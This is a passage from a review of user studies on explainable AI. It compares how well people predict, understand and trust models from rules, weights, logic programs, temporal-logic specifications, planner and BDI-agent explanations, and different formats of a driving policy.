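The students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two pictures. With anchors, 93.0% and 98.9% of the predictions they made were correct, compared with 57.5% and 76.3% with LIME. The students were faster with anchors in every comparison, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

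Whether these results favour rules depends on how one counts "I don't know". Multiplying the two percentages gives the approximate share of all cases that students predicted correctly. On the income data after one explanation, students predicted about 43% of cases correctly with an anchor and made no wrong predictions. With LIME they predicted about 61% correctly but got another 28% wrong. By the same calculation, students made more correct predictions with LIME in all six comparisons, including the two pictures. Anchors mainly helped students recognise when they didn't know, which is valuable if a false belief about the model does more harm than having no belief.

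Rules are also less useful for borderline cases. In one example, the black-box model predicted a 57% chance of a high income, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including the person's age range, race, occupation and marital status, so it applied to almost nobody else.

Hase and Bansal also used the income data but required an answer for every case. Before seeing explanations, their students predicted the model's output correctly about 71% of the time. LIME raised this by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% uncertainty range of about 9 points either way. Anchor raised it by 5.0 points, with a similar range, so its effect could have been zero. On film reviews, the gains were 1.0 point for LIME and 1.7 for Anchor, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

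This is weak evidence that weights are better than rules. Hase and Bansal didn't test the two methods directly against each other. The difference between them on the income data is about 6 points, with an uncertainty of about 12 points either way if the two estimates are independent. The study does show that the rules' large advantage in the Anchors experiment didn't carry over to a test in which people had to answer every question.

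One of Hase and Bansal's examples shows why an anchor can be little help in counterfactual simulation. The model rated a review as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The researchers then replaced several words, including "bittersweet", and asked students whether the rating would change. An anchor is sufficient for the model's rating, but the students needed to know whether it was necessary, so that removing it would change the rating. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct across all the explanation methods.

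Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's decision. These ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. People may therefore be poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them predict what a model will do.

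### Following a tree or doing the sum

The explanations in both of those studies approximated a black box. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) instead gave people the models themselves and asked them to work out the output by hand. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition question and said they had really tried.

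Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a probability) and a very small neural network. The inputs had names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could use outside knowledge. People first worked out the model's answer for one case, then predicted its answer after a small change to one input.

| Model | First answer right | Answer after the change right | Both right |
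|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question. People did clearly better with trees than with logistic regression on both questions, but how the tasks were presented probably contributed to the gap. People read the tree as a flow chart. For the logistic regression, they filled in a form that asked them to multiply each input by its weight, add the results and a constant to get a total, and then calculate 1/(1 + 2.7<sup>−total</sup>). If the result was above 0.5, the answer was yes. The final calculation was unnecessary because its result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive, so a scorecard that asked only whether the total was above zero would have been easier.

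Slack and colleagues also tested whether difficulty depends on how many operations a computer performs to reach an answer. In one of their trees, a case that ended five levels down took 17 operations, and a case that ended ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy also fell, but this trend was clear only for trees. By this measure, a large tree can be easy to follow for one applicant's case and hard for another's, depending on how many questions are on each path.

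### What makes a set of rules hard to use

*Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that some kinds of complexity slow people down much more than others, a difference that counting operations doesn't capture. The study used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules that can be read in any order. The rules described which foods imaginary aliens preferred or, in a medical version, which drugs suited their symptoms.

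Participants answered three kinds of question. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked whether a suggested recommendation fitted the rules, or decided whether changing one input would make a suggestion right or wrong. Separate experiments varied the size of the rule set, the number of intermediate concepts and how often relevant conditions reappeared. The researchers then estimated how much longer participants took with each addition, counting only correct answers.

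| Addition to the rules | Extra seconds, medical version | Extra seconds, food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of a relevant condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The estimates for repetition could be due to chance. The evidence on size is less consistent than the table suggests. According to the paper's text, size had a significant effect only in the food version, but the paper's results table gives stronger evidence for the medical version.

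An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use as a unit. The bank might define "overstretched" as having debts above 40% of income and a missed payment in the past twelve months, and then write "if overstretched, refuse". Without the concept, it would write out both conditions wherever it needs them. In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that abstractions like this can limit how much a person has to process at once. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, noted the drawback that they also give the reader an additional idea to take in.

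People took about 13 seconds longer in the medical version, and 8 seconds longer in the food version, when the rules named the concepts than when they spelled out the conditions. This surprised Lage and colleagues, who suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan. They also suggest testing concepts that are more familiar or recur more often. A loan officer who uses the word "overstretched" every day, for example, may well be faster with a rule that contains it. Still, the result shows that adding vocabulary can slow people down, which is a concern for proposals to make explanations easier this way, such as the Kambhampati group's plan to use concepts that people already share.

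None of these kinds of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so people probably coped with harder rules by taking longer. In a job with a queue of cases, the same complexity might lead to mistakes instead. People answered questions about a changed input less accurately than simple prediction questions, and took up to 21 seconds longer on average.

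### Rules and weights with equal fidelity

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two neural networks with six inputs each, one to predict whether a wine was high or low quality and the other to predict whether a mushroom was edible. They then fitted two surrogates to each network, a decision tree (which they call Rules) and a weighted sum (Weights). Both surrogates were global, so a participant used the same tree or the same weights throughout.

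The researchers chose the test cases so that each surrogate agreed with its network on 90% of them. A person who applied either explanation perfectly would score 90%, and a person who guessed would score about 50%. They also labelled the predictions only "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about poisonous mushrooms.

The main study had 340 online participants. One group saw the tree, another saw the weights, and a third saw one or the other at random. In the first session, everyone predicted the network's output for 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some trials and hidden in others. They learned the network's answer after each prediction. In the second session, they changed one input in each of 40 cases to try to reverse the network's answer, and got no feedback.

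On mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time with the tree and 65.6% with the weights. Hiding the tree lowered that group's accuracy to 63.9% on mushrooms, and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Hiding the weights made no clear difference. On wine, neither format had a clear lead when people could see the explanations, but the weights group did better from memory, by 72.3% to 63.9%.

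People trying to reverse the network's answer on wine also succeeded more often with the weights (43.6% of cases) than with the tree (26.8%). There was no clear difference on mushrooms.

The neural network for mushrooms depended on its inputs less linearly, which suits a tree. In a weighted sum, a given change in an input always has the same effect, whereas in a tree the effect can depend on the other inputs. But the mushroom tree also had two fewer end points than the wine tree, so it may just have been easier to read. With only two datasets, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

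Some participants saw a smaller explanation (a tree with two levels of questions or a sum with three weights), while others saw a larger one (three levels or six weights). The researchers found no significant effect of size and left it out of the rest of their analysis. This agrees with Lage and colleagues, who found that complexity affected people's speed but had no clear effect on their accuracy, although both studies used fairly small explanations.

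The memory result may help explain some of the earlier disagreement. Slack's participants did well with the tree, which they could look at while they answered. Rules did less well in Hase and Bansal's forward test, where students couldn't look back at the explained examples and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned. This is only a plausible reading, because the studies differed in many other ways. It suggests that a rule on a screen beside each application may help a loan officer more than a rule from last month's training course.

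### How people reasoned with each explanation

Before the main study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they used both kinds of explanation. From the recordings, the researchers identified seven strategies, three for predicting the network's answer and four for reversing it.

People who predicted from the weights used one of two strategies:

- **Approximate calculation.** They multiplied each value by its weight, ignored the small results and roughly added up the rest. This was difficult when the total was close to zero, because a small error could change the answer.
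- **Feature attribution.** They skipped the arithmetic and remembered only which inputs pushed the answer in which direction and roughly how strongly. One participant reasoned that low vinegar taint, low pH and high alcohol together meant Type 2.

People who predicted from the tree followed its branches. One participant checked that a wine's alcohol (13) was above 11, then that its vinegar taint was below 0.56, then that its sulphates (0.77) were above 0.5, which led to Type 2. When the tree was hidden, people tried to follow the same path from memory. Some forgot which input came next, and one compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72.

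When the weights were visible, some people reversed an answer by working backwards through the sum. One participant needed to bring a total of 290 below zero and saw that height had a weight of 90, so they divided 290 by 90 to get the required reduction in height, just over 3. Others used their rough sense of the weights and moved an influential input until they thought the answer would change. With the tree, people moved an input across a threshold, usually at the first or last question on the path. Some people with either explanation repeated an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case.

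These strategies suggest why hiding the tree did more damage. Someone who forgets one of six weights can still make a reasonable guess from the other five, but someone who forgets the tree's first question doesn't know which branch to follow.

### A computer model of the reader

Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer model that simulates a person using an explanation. Its three main parts represent memory, decisions and the choice of strategy.

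The memory part stores each fact separately and gives it an activation score:

$$A = \ln\left(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\right) - m + \varepsilon$$

Here *t<sub>j</sub>* is the time since the simulated person's *j*th use of the fact, *m* is the number of ways the fact fails to match what they are trying to recall, and ε is random noise. They remember the fact if its score exceeds a threshold, so frequent and recent use makes remembering it more likely.

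Each weight is one fact to remember, but each question in a tree involves several: which input to check, the threshold, and where each branch leads. The answer at the end is one more. Following two questions to an answer from memory therefore takes about seven correct recalls. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, a person would complete the path only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

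The decision part turns evidence into an answer. For weights, the strength of the evidence is

$$E = \frac{\left|\sum_r w_r x_r\right|}{\sum_r \left|w_r x_r\right|}$$

where *x<sub>r</sub>* is the value of an input and *w<sub>r</sub>* is its weight. Suppose three inputs contribute +5, −3 and +1. The total is 3 and the sizes add up to 9, so *E* is 0.33. If all three contributions were positive, *E* would be 1. For a tree, the evidence is stronger when the values along the path are further from their thresholds.

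The chance that the simulated person gives the answer that the evidence favours is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2aE/\nu^2}}$$

where *a* is the effort they put in and ν is the amount of noise in their thinking. With *a* and ν both set to 1, evidence of 0.33 gives a 66% chance and evidence of 1 gives an 88% chance. Conflicting inputs therefore lead to more mistakes.

The third part selects a strategy by weighing accuracy against time:

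$$V = P(\text{correct}) - \gamma T$$

*T* is the expected time in seconds, and γ is how much accuracy the person would give up to save one second. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to train this part to identify which strategies tend to have the highest value. In the wine simulations with the explanation visible, using feature attribution gave the right answer 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while following the tree gave the right answer 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. The tree is the better choice for anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy to save a second. CoXAM uses this trade-off to explain a preference for trees even where weights are slightly more accurate, much as Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account would predict.

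The researchers fitted CoXAM's memory threshold, noise and value of time to each participant's first-session answers. CoXAM then reproduced the average accuracy in the 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points and a correlation of .91. After similar fitting for the second session, the error was 5.5 points and the correlation was .72.

This is a good fit, but the researchers tested CoXAM on the same people whose answers they had used to adjust it. Predicting the scores of new people with a new explanation would be a harder test. For people who used the tree on mushrooms, the researchers also tried a much simpler model, which assumed that people followed the tree with occasional random slips. It fitted slightly better than CoXAM once they penalised CoXAM for its extra settings. CoXAM's times also come partly from assumptions, such as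 one second to read an item and two seconds for a mental calculation.

### When the explanation puts the boundary in the wrong place

CoXAM also suggests a possible reason people did so badly at using the tree to reverse the wine network's answers. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the neural network changed its answer, whether or not the surrogate did. In the simulations, they recorded whether each of the two changed its answer.

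| Simulated strategy, explanation visible | Reversed the explanation's answer | Reversed the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wine: crossing a threshold in the tree | 61.3% | 33.2% |
| Wine: working backwards from the weights | 57.0% | 47.3% |
| Mushrooms: crossing a threshold in the tree | 69.4% | 49.0% |
| Mushrooms: working backwards from the weights | 69.5% | 48.9% |

On the wine data, the simulated readers were at least as good at reversing the tree's answer as at reversing the weighted sum's. But the network's answer often didn't change when the tree's did. The tree's dividing line between the two types of wine seems to have been in the wrong place, so a reader could understand the tree correctly and still fail to reverse the network's answer.

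The 90% fidelity didn't prevent this, because the researchers had set it on the original cases, not the edited ones. They had also asked people to change an input just enough to reverse the answer, which leads a careful reader to stop right beside the surrogate's dividing line, where Burger's experiment found that surrogates can be least accurate. In the simulations, larger changes succeeded more often.

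Other simulated failures came from shortcuts. CoXAM estimated that people with the tree repeated an earlier change in about 43% of trials. With the explanation visible, repeating the change reversed the network's answer only 21% of the time on wine and 33% on mushrooms. All of these figures describe simulated readers, so they suggest causes for the human results but don't prove them.

The human results are also limited because they come only from people who passed a comprehension check. Bin Rawshan and colleagues kept 340 people and excluded 300. Lage and colleagues kept 367 of 900 and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions. Such checks are reasonable in a study of how people use an explanation they can read. But if one format confused more people than another, the screening would have hidden part of the difference. A bank also can't screen applicants this way before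 explaining why it refused them.

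## Experiments with logic programs, formal specifications and rule-based agents

The rules in those experiments described one case at a time, such as a single wine or a single applicant. Symbolic AI also has richer languages that can express how several things are related or the order in which events must happen. Researchers often call these languages readable, and a few have tested whether people can use them. The tests mostly measured understanding, and only one, from 2026, also measured self-reported trust in the system.

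### Learning from a logic program

A logic program is a list of facts and if-then rules about relations. This one defines a grandparent:

```
father(john, mary).
mother(mary, harry).
parent(X, Y) :- father(X, Y).
parent(X, Y) :- mother(X, Y).
grandparent(X, Y) :- parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y).
```

The first two lines state the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. In the rules, ":-" means "if", a comma between conditions means "and", and capital letters stand for anybody. The last line means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. To check whether John is Harry's grandparent, a reader has to find a suitable Z, and Mary fits.

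Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that writes such programs. Given a family tree, some pairs of people who are grandparent and grandchild, and some pairs who aren't, it searches for rules that cover all the grandparent-grandchild pairs and none of the others. The resulting program is a transparent model.

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a real system could meet the highest standard.

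They disguised the grandparent relation as a made-up chemistry problem and gave it to 43 students who knew Prolog, the language of the program above. One group of 22 saw only facts and examples, tried to write the rule themselves, and then answered seven questions about the relation. Only one student found the rule, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7. They then read the rules found by a learning system called Metagol and averaged 5.24 on a similar test. Another 21 students read Metagol's rules without trying to find them first and averaged 4.33, which wasn't significantly different from 5.24.

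Practice can't explain most of this gain, because the students who went straight to the rules also scored far above 1.76. The low starting score may exaggerate the gain, though. Five of the seven questions were about whether the relation held for a given pair, and guessing would earn about 2.5 points on those alone, so some students had probably given up. The experiment also compared a correct rule with no rule, so it doesn't show that students learn more from a logic program than from a diagram or a plain sentence.

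*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still describes this as the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and recommends the standard as a goal for AI systems that do science. Muggleton and colleagues measured understanding but didn't ask about trust, and the students never had to decide whether to rely on the rules, which were always right. Researchers did later ask about trust when they tested program-style explanations of a driving policy.

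### Names and intermediate concepts

In an earlier experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students four programs about family relationships, with the real names replaced ("grandparent", for example, became "p"). The students answered seven questions about each program and suggested a name for it.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Average score, correct name | Average score, wrong name |
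|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

"Ancestor" was the hardest, although its program is short, so the length of a program is a poor guide to how hard it is to read. Its definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y.

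Students who recognised a program answered more questions correctly, but asking students to name the program before the questions didn't help, so finding the right name may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it. Students understood programs better when the rules used familiar words such as "father" and "mother" instead of meaningless labels, which supports Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that symbols must mean something to the reader.

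The researchers also tested an intermediate concept, "parent", which shortens the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three. The concept didn't help in general. The only sign of a benefit was for the great-grandparent program when the labels were meaningless and the students named it last, and that could have been chance (p = .09). Lage and colleagues likewise found that naming intermediate concepts didn't make rules easier to use.

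### When a correct program makes people worse

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a learned program can also harm a human learner. The researchers' system learned to win noughts and crosses. People already play that game well, and three trials with it found no consistent effect of explanations. The researchers therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. Every position matches one in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

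The program had separate rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules relied on pairs, where a pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty.

- **One move:** make a move that wins.
- **Two moves:** make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- **Three moves:** make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you have no pairs but can win by the two-move rule.

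The researchers showed participants the rules as short texts and pictures, not as program code. These explained why one move was right and where the alternative would lead. The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online and selected for middling scores on a first test. Half practised with these explanations, while the other half saw only which moves were correct. Everyone then took a second test.

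Explanations made no clear difference to one-move wins. People who had seen them did better on two-move wins (p = .028). On three-move wins, the two groups started level, but the group with explanations got worse after seeing them (p = .005). Only the three-move result meets the threshold of about .017 set by a standard correction for testing three kinds of position, so the evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of help. A sample of university students showed no clear effect, but that analysis included only nine of them.

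Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window", which has two limits. The first concerns how many possible programs a learner would have to consider:

$$B = m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of basic concepts, *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and *n* is the number of rules a person can take in. The Island Game program had four templates, two concepts and up to two conditions per rule, so each rule could take 4 × 2³ = 32 forms. That gives 1,024 possible programs with two rules and about a million with four. The three-move strategy needs seven rules when written out in full, which gives about 34 billion possible programs. Above the limit, the theory predicts that people will learn only part of the strategy and play worse.

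The other limit is that an explanation should help only if applying it takes less work than solving the problem directly. Counting pairs saves a player from imagining every reply, but the one-move rule offers no such shortcut. Vasconcelos and colleagues give a similar account of when people find explanations worth using.

The theory fits the results, but the researchers used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could take in. The estimated limit was about two rules for the online group and four for the students. Testing the theory with new participants and a different game would be fairer. Although explanations helped with two-move wins, only 2 of 37 written answers from online participants who had seen explanations described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from those who hadn't.

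Later work suggests that the way a program is taught matters too. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) found that for some pairs of tasks, people understood more when they learned them in one order than in the other, and that explanations of an earlier task could help with a later one. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by a language model do not yet suffice to teach people an active learning strategy.

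The three-move rule correctly described a winning strategy, but people played worse after seeing it. An explanation can therefore be faithful without helping people understand. None of these results is evidence about trust.

### Checking a robot against a specification

Temporal logic describes what must happen over time. Engineers use it to write formal specifications, which are exact statements of what a system must and must not do. Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies it to measurements such as distance. An invented specification for a robot playing capture the flag might be:

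$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(d_{\text{red}} > 1)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[0,15]}(d_{\text{flag}} < 1)$$

**G** means "always", **F** means "at some point", and ∧ means "and". The brackets give the period in seconds. So the robot must stay more than one metre from every red opponent for the first 20 seconds and come within one metre of the flag at some point in the first 15 seconds.

Each part of the formula is easy to translate, but omissions are harder to see. If a player wins by bringing the flag home, this specification is inadequate, because a robot could reach the flag, stop there and still satisfy the formula. To approve the specification, a person has to consider every plan it allows.

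In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can work out what a formal specification allows. They recruited 62 adults from the general public and from research groups that work on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). After instruction and practice questions, each person judged whether each of 30 specifications for a simple capture-the-flag game guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to satisfy.

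People answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. But half of the specifications in the full set guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would score about 50% on average.

Many people leaned towards approval. They were right more often than wrong when a specification guaranteed a win, but the reverse was true when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. When checking a robot for safety, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one.

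The researchers showed each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The complexity of the specifications had no significant effect either, although they were all fairly short.

People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (.28). Only 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with the subject, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The researchers didn't assign anyone to training, so experienced people may have done better for other reasons. Siu and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Rick Vinter, in which years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

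Checking a single run of a system seems easier. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers who already knew a related logic whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found higher accuracy than in their own study, but people again seemed to find mismatches harder to recognise than matches. The participants' training and having two possible answers instead of three may also have raised the scores.

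Formal methods researchers had mostly taken readability for granted. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was readable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues followed up in *STL* (2024) by trying active learning, in which people work through the material themselves. They concluded that it can make people more engaged, but that formal specifications are still not inherently readable for this purpose.

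*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still calls temporal logic interpretable, but accepts that non-experts struggle to write it. Users of its system accept or reject example runs instead of writing formulas, and the system finds a formula that fits their answers. This is consistent with Siu and colleagues' advice to show people examples alongside specifications.

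Siu's participants rated confidence in their own answers, not trust in the robot. Because no system gave them advice to follow or override, their readiness to approve bad specifications only resembles over-reliance.

### Explaining an opaque planner in familiar concepts

The studies above used programs and specifications that people could read directly. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) tested post-hoc symbolic explanations of a planner whose internal model people can't read. The system, from Kambhampati's group, explains rejected plans in concepts that users know.

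To find out whether an action requires some condition, the system samples situations in which the action works. If the condition is absent from one of them, the action doesn't need it. If it is present, the system becomes more confident that the action does:

$$q_{\text{new}} = \frac{q}{q + r(1-q)}$$

Here *q* is the probability, before the new observation, that the action needs the condition, and *r* is how often the condition holds in general. When *q* = 0.5, one observation raises the probability to 0.91 if the condition holds in 10% of situations, but only to 0.503 if it holds in 99%. The system can therefore estimate how likely its explanation is to be true, which a plain rule doesn't show.

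In one user study, graduate students compared these symbolic explanations with simpler ones. When a plan was impossible, the simpler explanation showed which action failed and where, while the symbolic one also gave the missing condition. Of 20 students, 19 found the symbolic explanation more useful. When a plan was possible but costly, the simpler explanation listed the cost of each action, and the symbolic one linked the costs to concepts. The paper's main text reports that 16 of 20 students preferred the symbolic version, but the appendix gives 14. If students had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time.

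Students may have preferred these explanations because they gave a reason, not because they were symbolic. The other user study used a stronger comparison. Students played a puzzle game in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. After a forbidden move, one group read which condition was unmet, and the other saw a saliency map, an image that highlights the areas most important to an AI player. The highlighted areas included the switch.

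Students with the symbolic explanation finished in 44 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds for those with the map. They also took fewer steps (36 compared with 53). The difference in time was statistically significant (p = .021), although the map group's average had a margin of about 62 seconds either way. The researchers excluded 12 of 60 responses because the students didn't report looking at the explanation.

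This is good evidence that people can learn a hidden rule faster from a short statement than from a highlighted picture. But the study measured how well people understood the game, not whether they could predict the planner's choices. It also didn't test the benefit of using a person's own concepts, because other students supplied the concepts for the puzzle games and the researchers wrote those for the other game. Players of the switch puzzle also studied five concepts and took a quiz before they started.

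Sreedharan and colleagues didn't measure trust either. They warn that such explanations could lead people to trust an agent too much if it doesn't act according to its internal model.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) measured trust. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it can use to achieve them, so software can build an explanation directly from the structure that controls the agent.

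Winikoff's example is an agent that fetches coffee from a staff kitchen. When asked why it picked up its own staff card, it can give a full explanation with six parts: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, a colleague with a coffee machine was out, it preferred its own card to someone else's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. A contrastive explanation answers a narrower question, such as why it used its own card instead of a colleague's. This explanation includes only two of the six parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

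Winikoff randomly assigned online participants to receive full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. The table gives each group's median trust on a five-point scale.

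| Explanation | Pancake robot | Rescue drone |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 | 3.17 |

A later passage of the paper reports the two medians for full explanations the other way round. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (p = .009 for the robot and .042 for the drone), but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

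Both kinds of explanation were symbolic and came from the agent's actual decision structure, so the difference between them can't be due to symbolic form or poor fidelity. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations reduce trust. He regarded the systems as trustworthy and counted higher trust as a success, but the results don't show whether lower trust was a mistake, because participants never had to decide whether to follow a system that might be wrong.

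The experiment is weaker evidence about understanding, because participants only rated their own. Participants given contrastive explanations rated their understanding higher than those given full explanations in one of six situations, and with so many comparisons that difference could easily be due to chance.

When Winikoff showed all participants both full and contrastive explanations, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. In one situation where they preferred the full explanation, the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation gave the reason it hadn't thrown the pancake instead, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people may not have been wondering about throwing it, and recommends letting users say which alternative they have in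 mind.

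## Experiments that compare formats and ask people how much they trust them

Winikoff varied how much an explanation told people, and trust changed with it. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) tested whether the same content earns more trust as a chart than as a sentence or a program. They explained one simulated self-driving car in four formats. Other researchers have compared different kinds of explanation, so the content changed along with the format. Neither Tambwekar and Gombolay nor the largest of these other comparisons found that any format clearly raised trust.

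### One driving policy in four forms

The simulated car drives on a three-lane, one-way highway. Its policy, the procedure that picks its next action, is a decision tree. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose the tree from 200 driving policies that people had written for an earlier project. It is one of the largest, with seven yes-or-no questions on three levels, so the car always reaches an action after three answers.

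They presented this policy as a tree, as a program, as a paragraph of text built from a template, and as a simplified text with plainer wording and indentation. An invented policy with only two questions shows how the last three differ. The template text might be: "If a car is close ahead, check whether the left lane is free. If the left lane is free, move left. If the left lane is not free, slow down. If no car is close ahead, speed up." The simplified text might be:

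```
When another car is close ahead:
    Move left if you can.
    Otherwise slow down.
When the road is clear, speed up.
```

And the program might be:

```
if car_close_ahead:
    if left_lane_free:
        move_left()
    else:
        slow_down()
else:
    speed_up()
```

The car actually follows the tree, so each version is a complete account of a transparent model and fidelity can't differ between them. This makes the experiment an unusually clean test of format. It is slightly uncertain, though, whether the text came from a template. *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2022), an earlier account of the same experiment with the same 231 participants and estimates, describes the paragraph as one from the collection, where people had described their own trees in words. A paragraph that a person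 wrote may be less systematic than one from a template.

The researchers recruited participants online and showed each person only one of the four formats. Before that, each participant watched one of two one-minute videos. The car followed the same policy in both videos, but it reached a finish line in one and crashed in the other. This design produced eight groups.

Participants then watched four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. Afterwards they answered the same four questions with an explanation in front of them. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire about usefulness, ease of use, attitude, intention to use and trust.

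The main score compares the two rounds of predictions:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and *c* is the person's confidence, from 0.2 ("not confident") to 1 ("extremely confident"). "Before" and "after" refer to seeing the explanation. (The text of the 2023 preprint, Tambwekar and Gombolay's *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, swaps the two labels, and the 2024 version corrects them.)

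Suppose a person first gets two questions right with confidence 0.6 and two wrong with confidence 0.4. Their first total is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. With the explanation, they get three right with confidence 0.8 and one wrong with confidence 0.6, for a total of 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. Their score is the difference between the two totals, 1.4 out of a possible 8.

The score sensibly rewards people for being confident when they are right, but it mixes confidence with understanding. Someone who got all four questions right both times would gain 1.6 points just by raising their confidence from 0.6 to 1 on each question. The researchers therefore also counted correct predictions.

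The experiment had no control group that answered the questions twice without an explanation. Some of the improvement in every group may have come from seeing the clips a second time, so the results show how the formats rank but not how much any of them helped.

### People predicted better with trees but preferred text

People who saw the tree made an estimated 1.26 more correct predictions out of four than people who saw the simplified text, and 1.14 more than people who saw the template text. On the confidence-weighted score, people who saw the tree scored 2.52 points higher than people who saw the simplified text, and people who saw the program scored 1.41 points higher.

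The ratings showed the opposite pattern. People rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program harder to use than any other format and were more willing to use an agent with the simplified text than one with the program. The researchers mathematically transformed the usefulness ratings before analysing them, so the published differences are not in points on the rating scale.

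Some comments suggest why the program got poor ratings. One person called it "functionally useless" for the task, and another said it made them doubt their first answer. Participants also criticized the simplified text. One complained that it used separate sentences for left and right where one would have been enough, and another ignored it and relied on the video. Self-described visual and verbal learners did not respond to the formats in clearly different ways.

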